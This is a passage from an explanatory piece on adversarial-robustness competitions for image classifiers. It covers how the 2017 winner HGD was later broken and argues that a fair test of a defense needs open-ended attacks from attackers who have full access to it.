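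The contest also produced much of the evidence against its winner, TSAIL's denoiser HGD. The worst-case column was the first public sign of trouble. The rules required teams to publish their entries, which let Xie and colleagues use 2017 attacks to reduce TSAIL's score to 0.04% and gave Athalye and Carlini access to HGD's code and weights. The average score misled people, as did the assumption that a defense that worked against attackers who had never seen the denoiser would also work against those who had.

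The winning defenses in both of the stricter 2018 contests kept some accuracy in white-box tests, but the rules may not be the only reason. By that summer, researchers had broken HGD and most of the ICLR defenses, and adversarial training was the obvious method to enter. Even with a better scoring rule, a new kind of purifier might have passed the all-or-nothing test at CAAD 2018 because none of the 48 attackers would have had a copy to study, which is also why HGD did well in 2017.

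When a competition tests a purifier, the attackers' access and time matter at least as much as the score. Attackers need the complete system, enough computation to average over its random choices, and a chance to respond after the defender has finished. The open-ended contest proposed in 2018 comes closest to meeting these conditions, and it would be a better test than either a designer's own evaluation or a fixed set of attacks. It would still give only an upper bound on robustness, and that bound would mean little if few people had tried to break the defense. The organizers would therefore need to publish how many serious attempts each entry had survived and what the attackers had tried.
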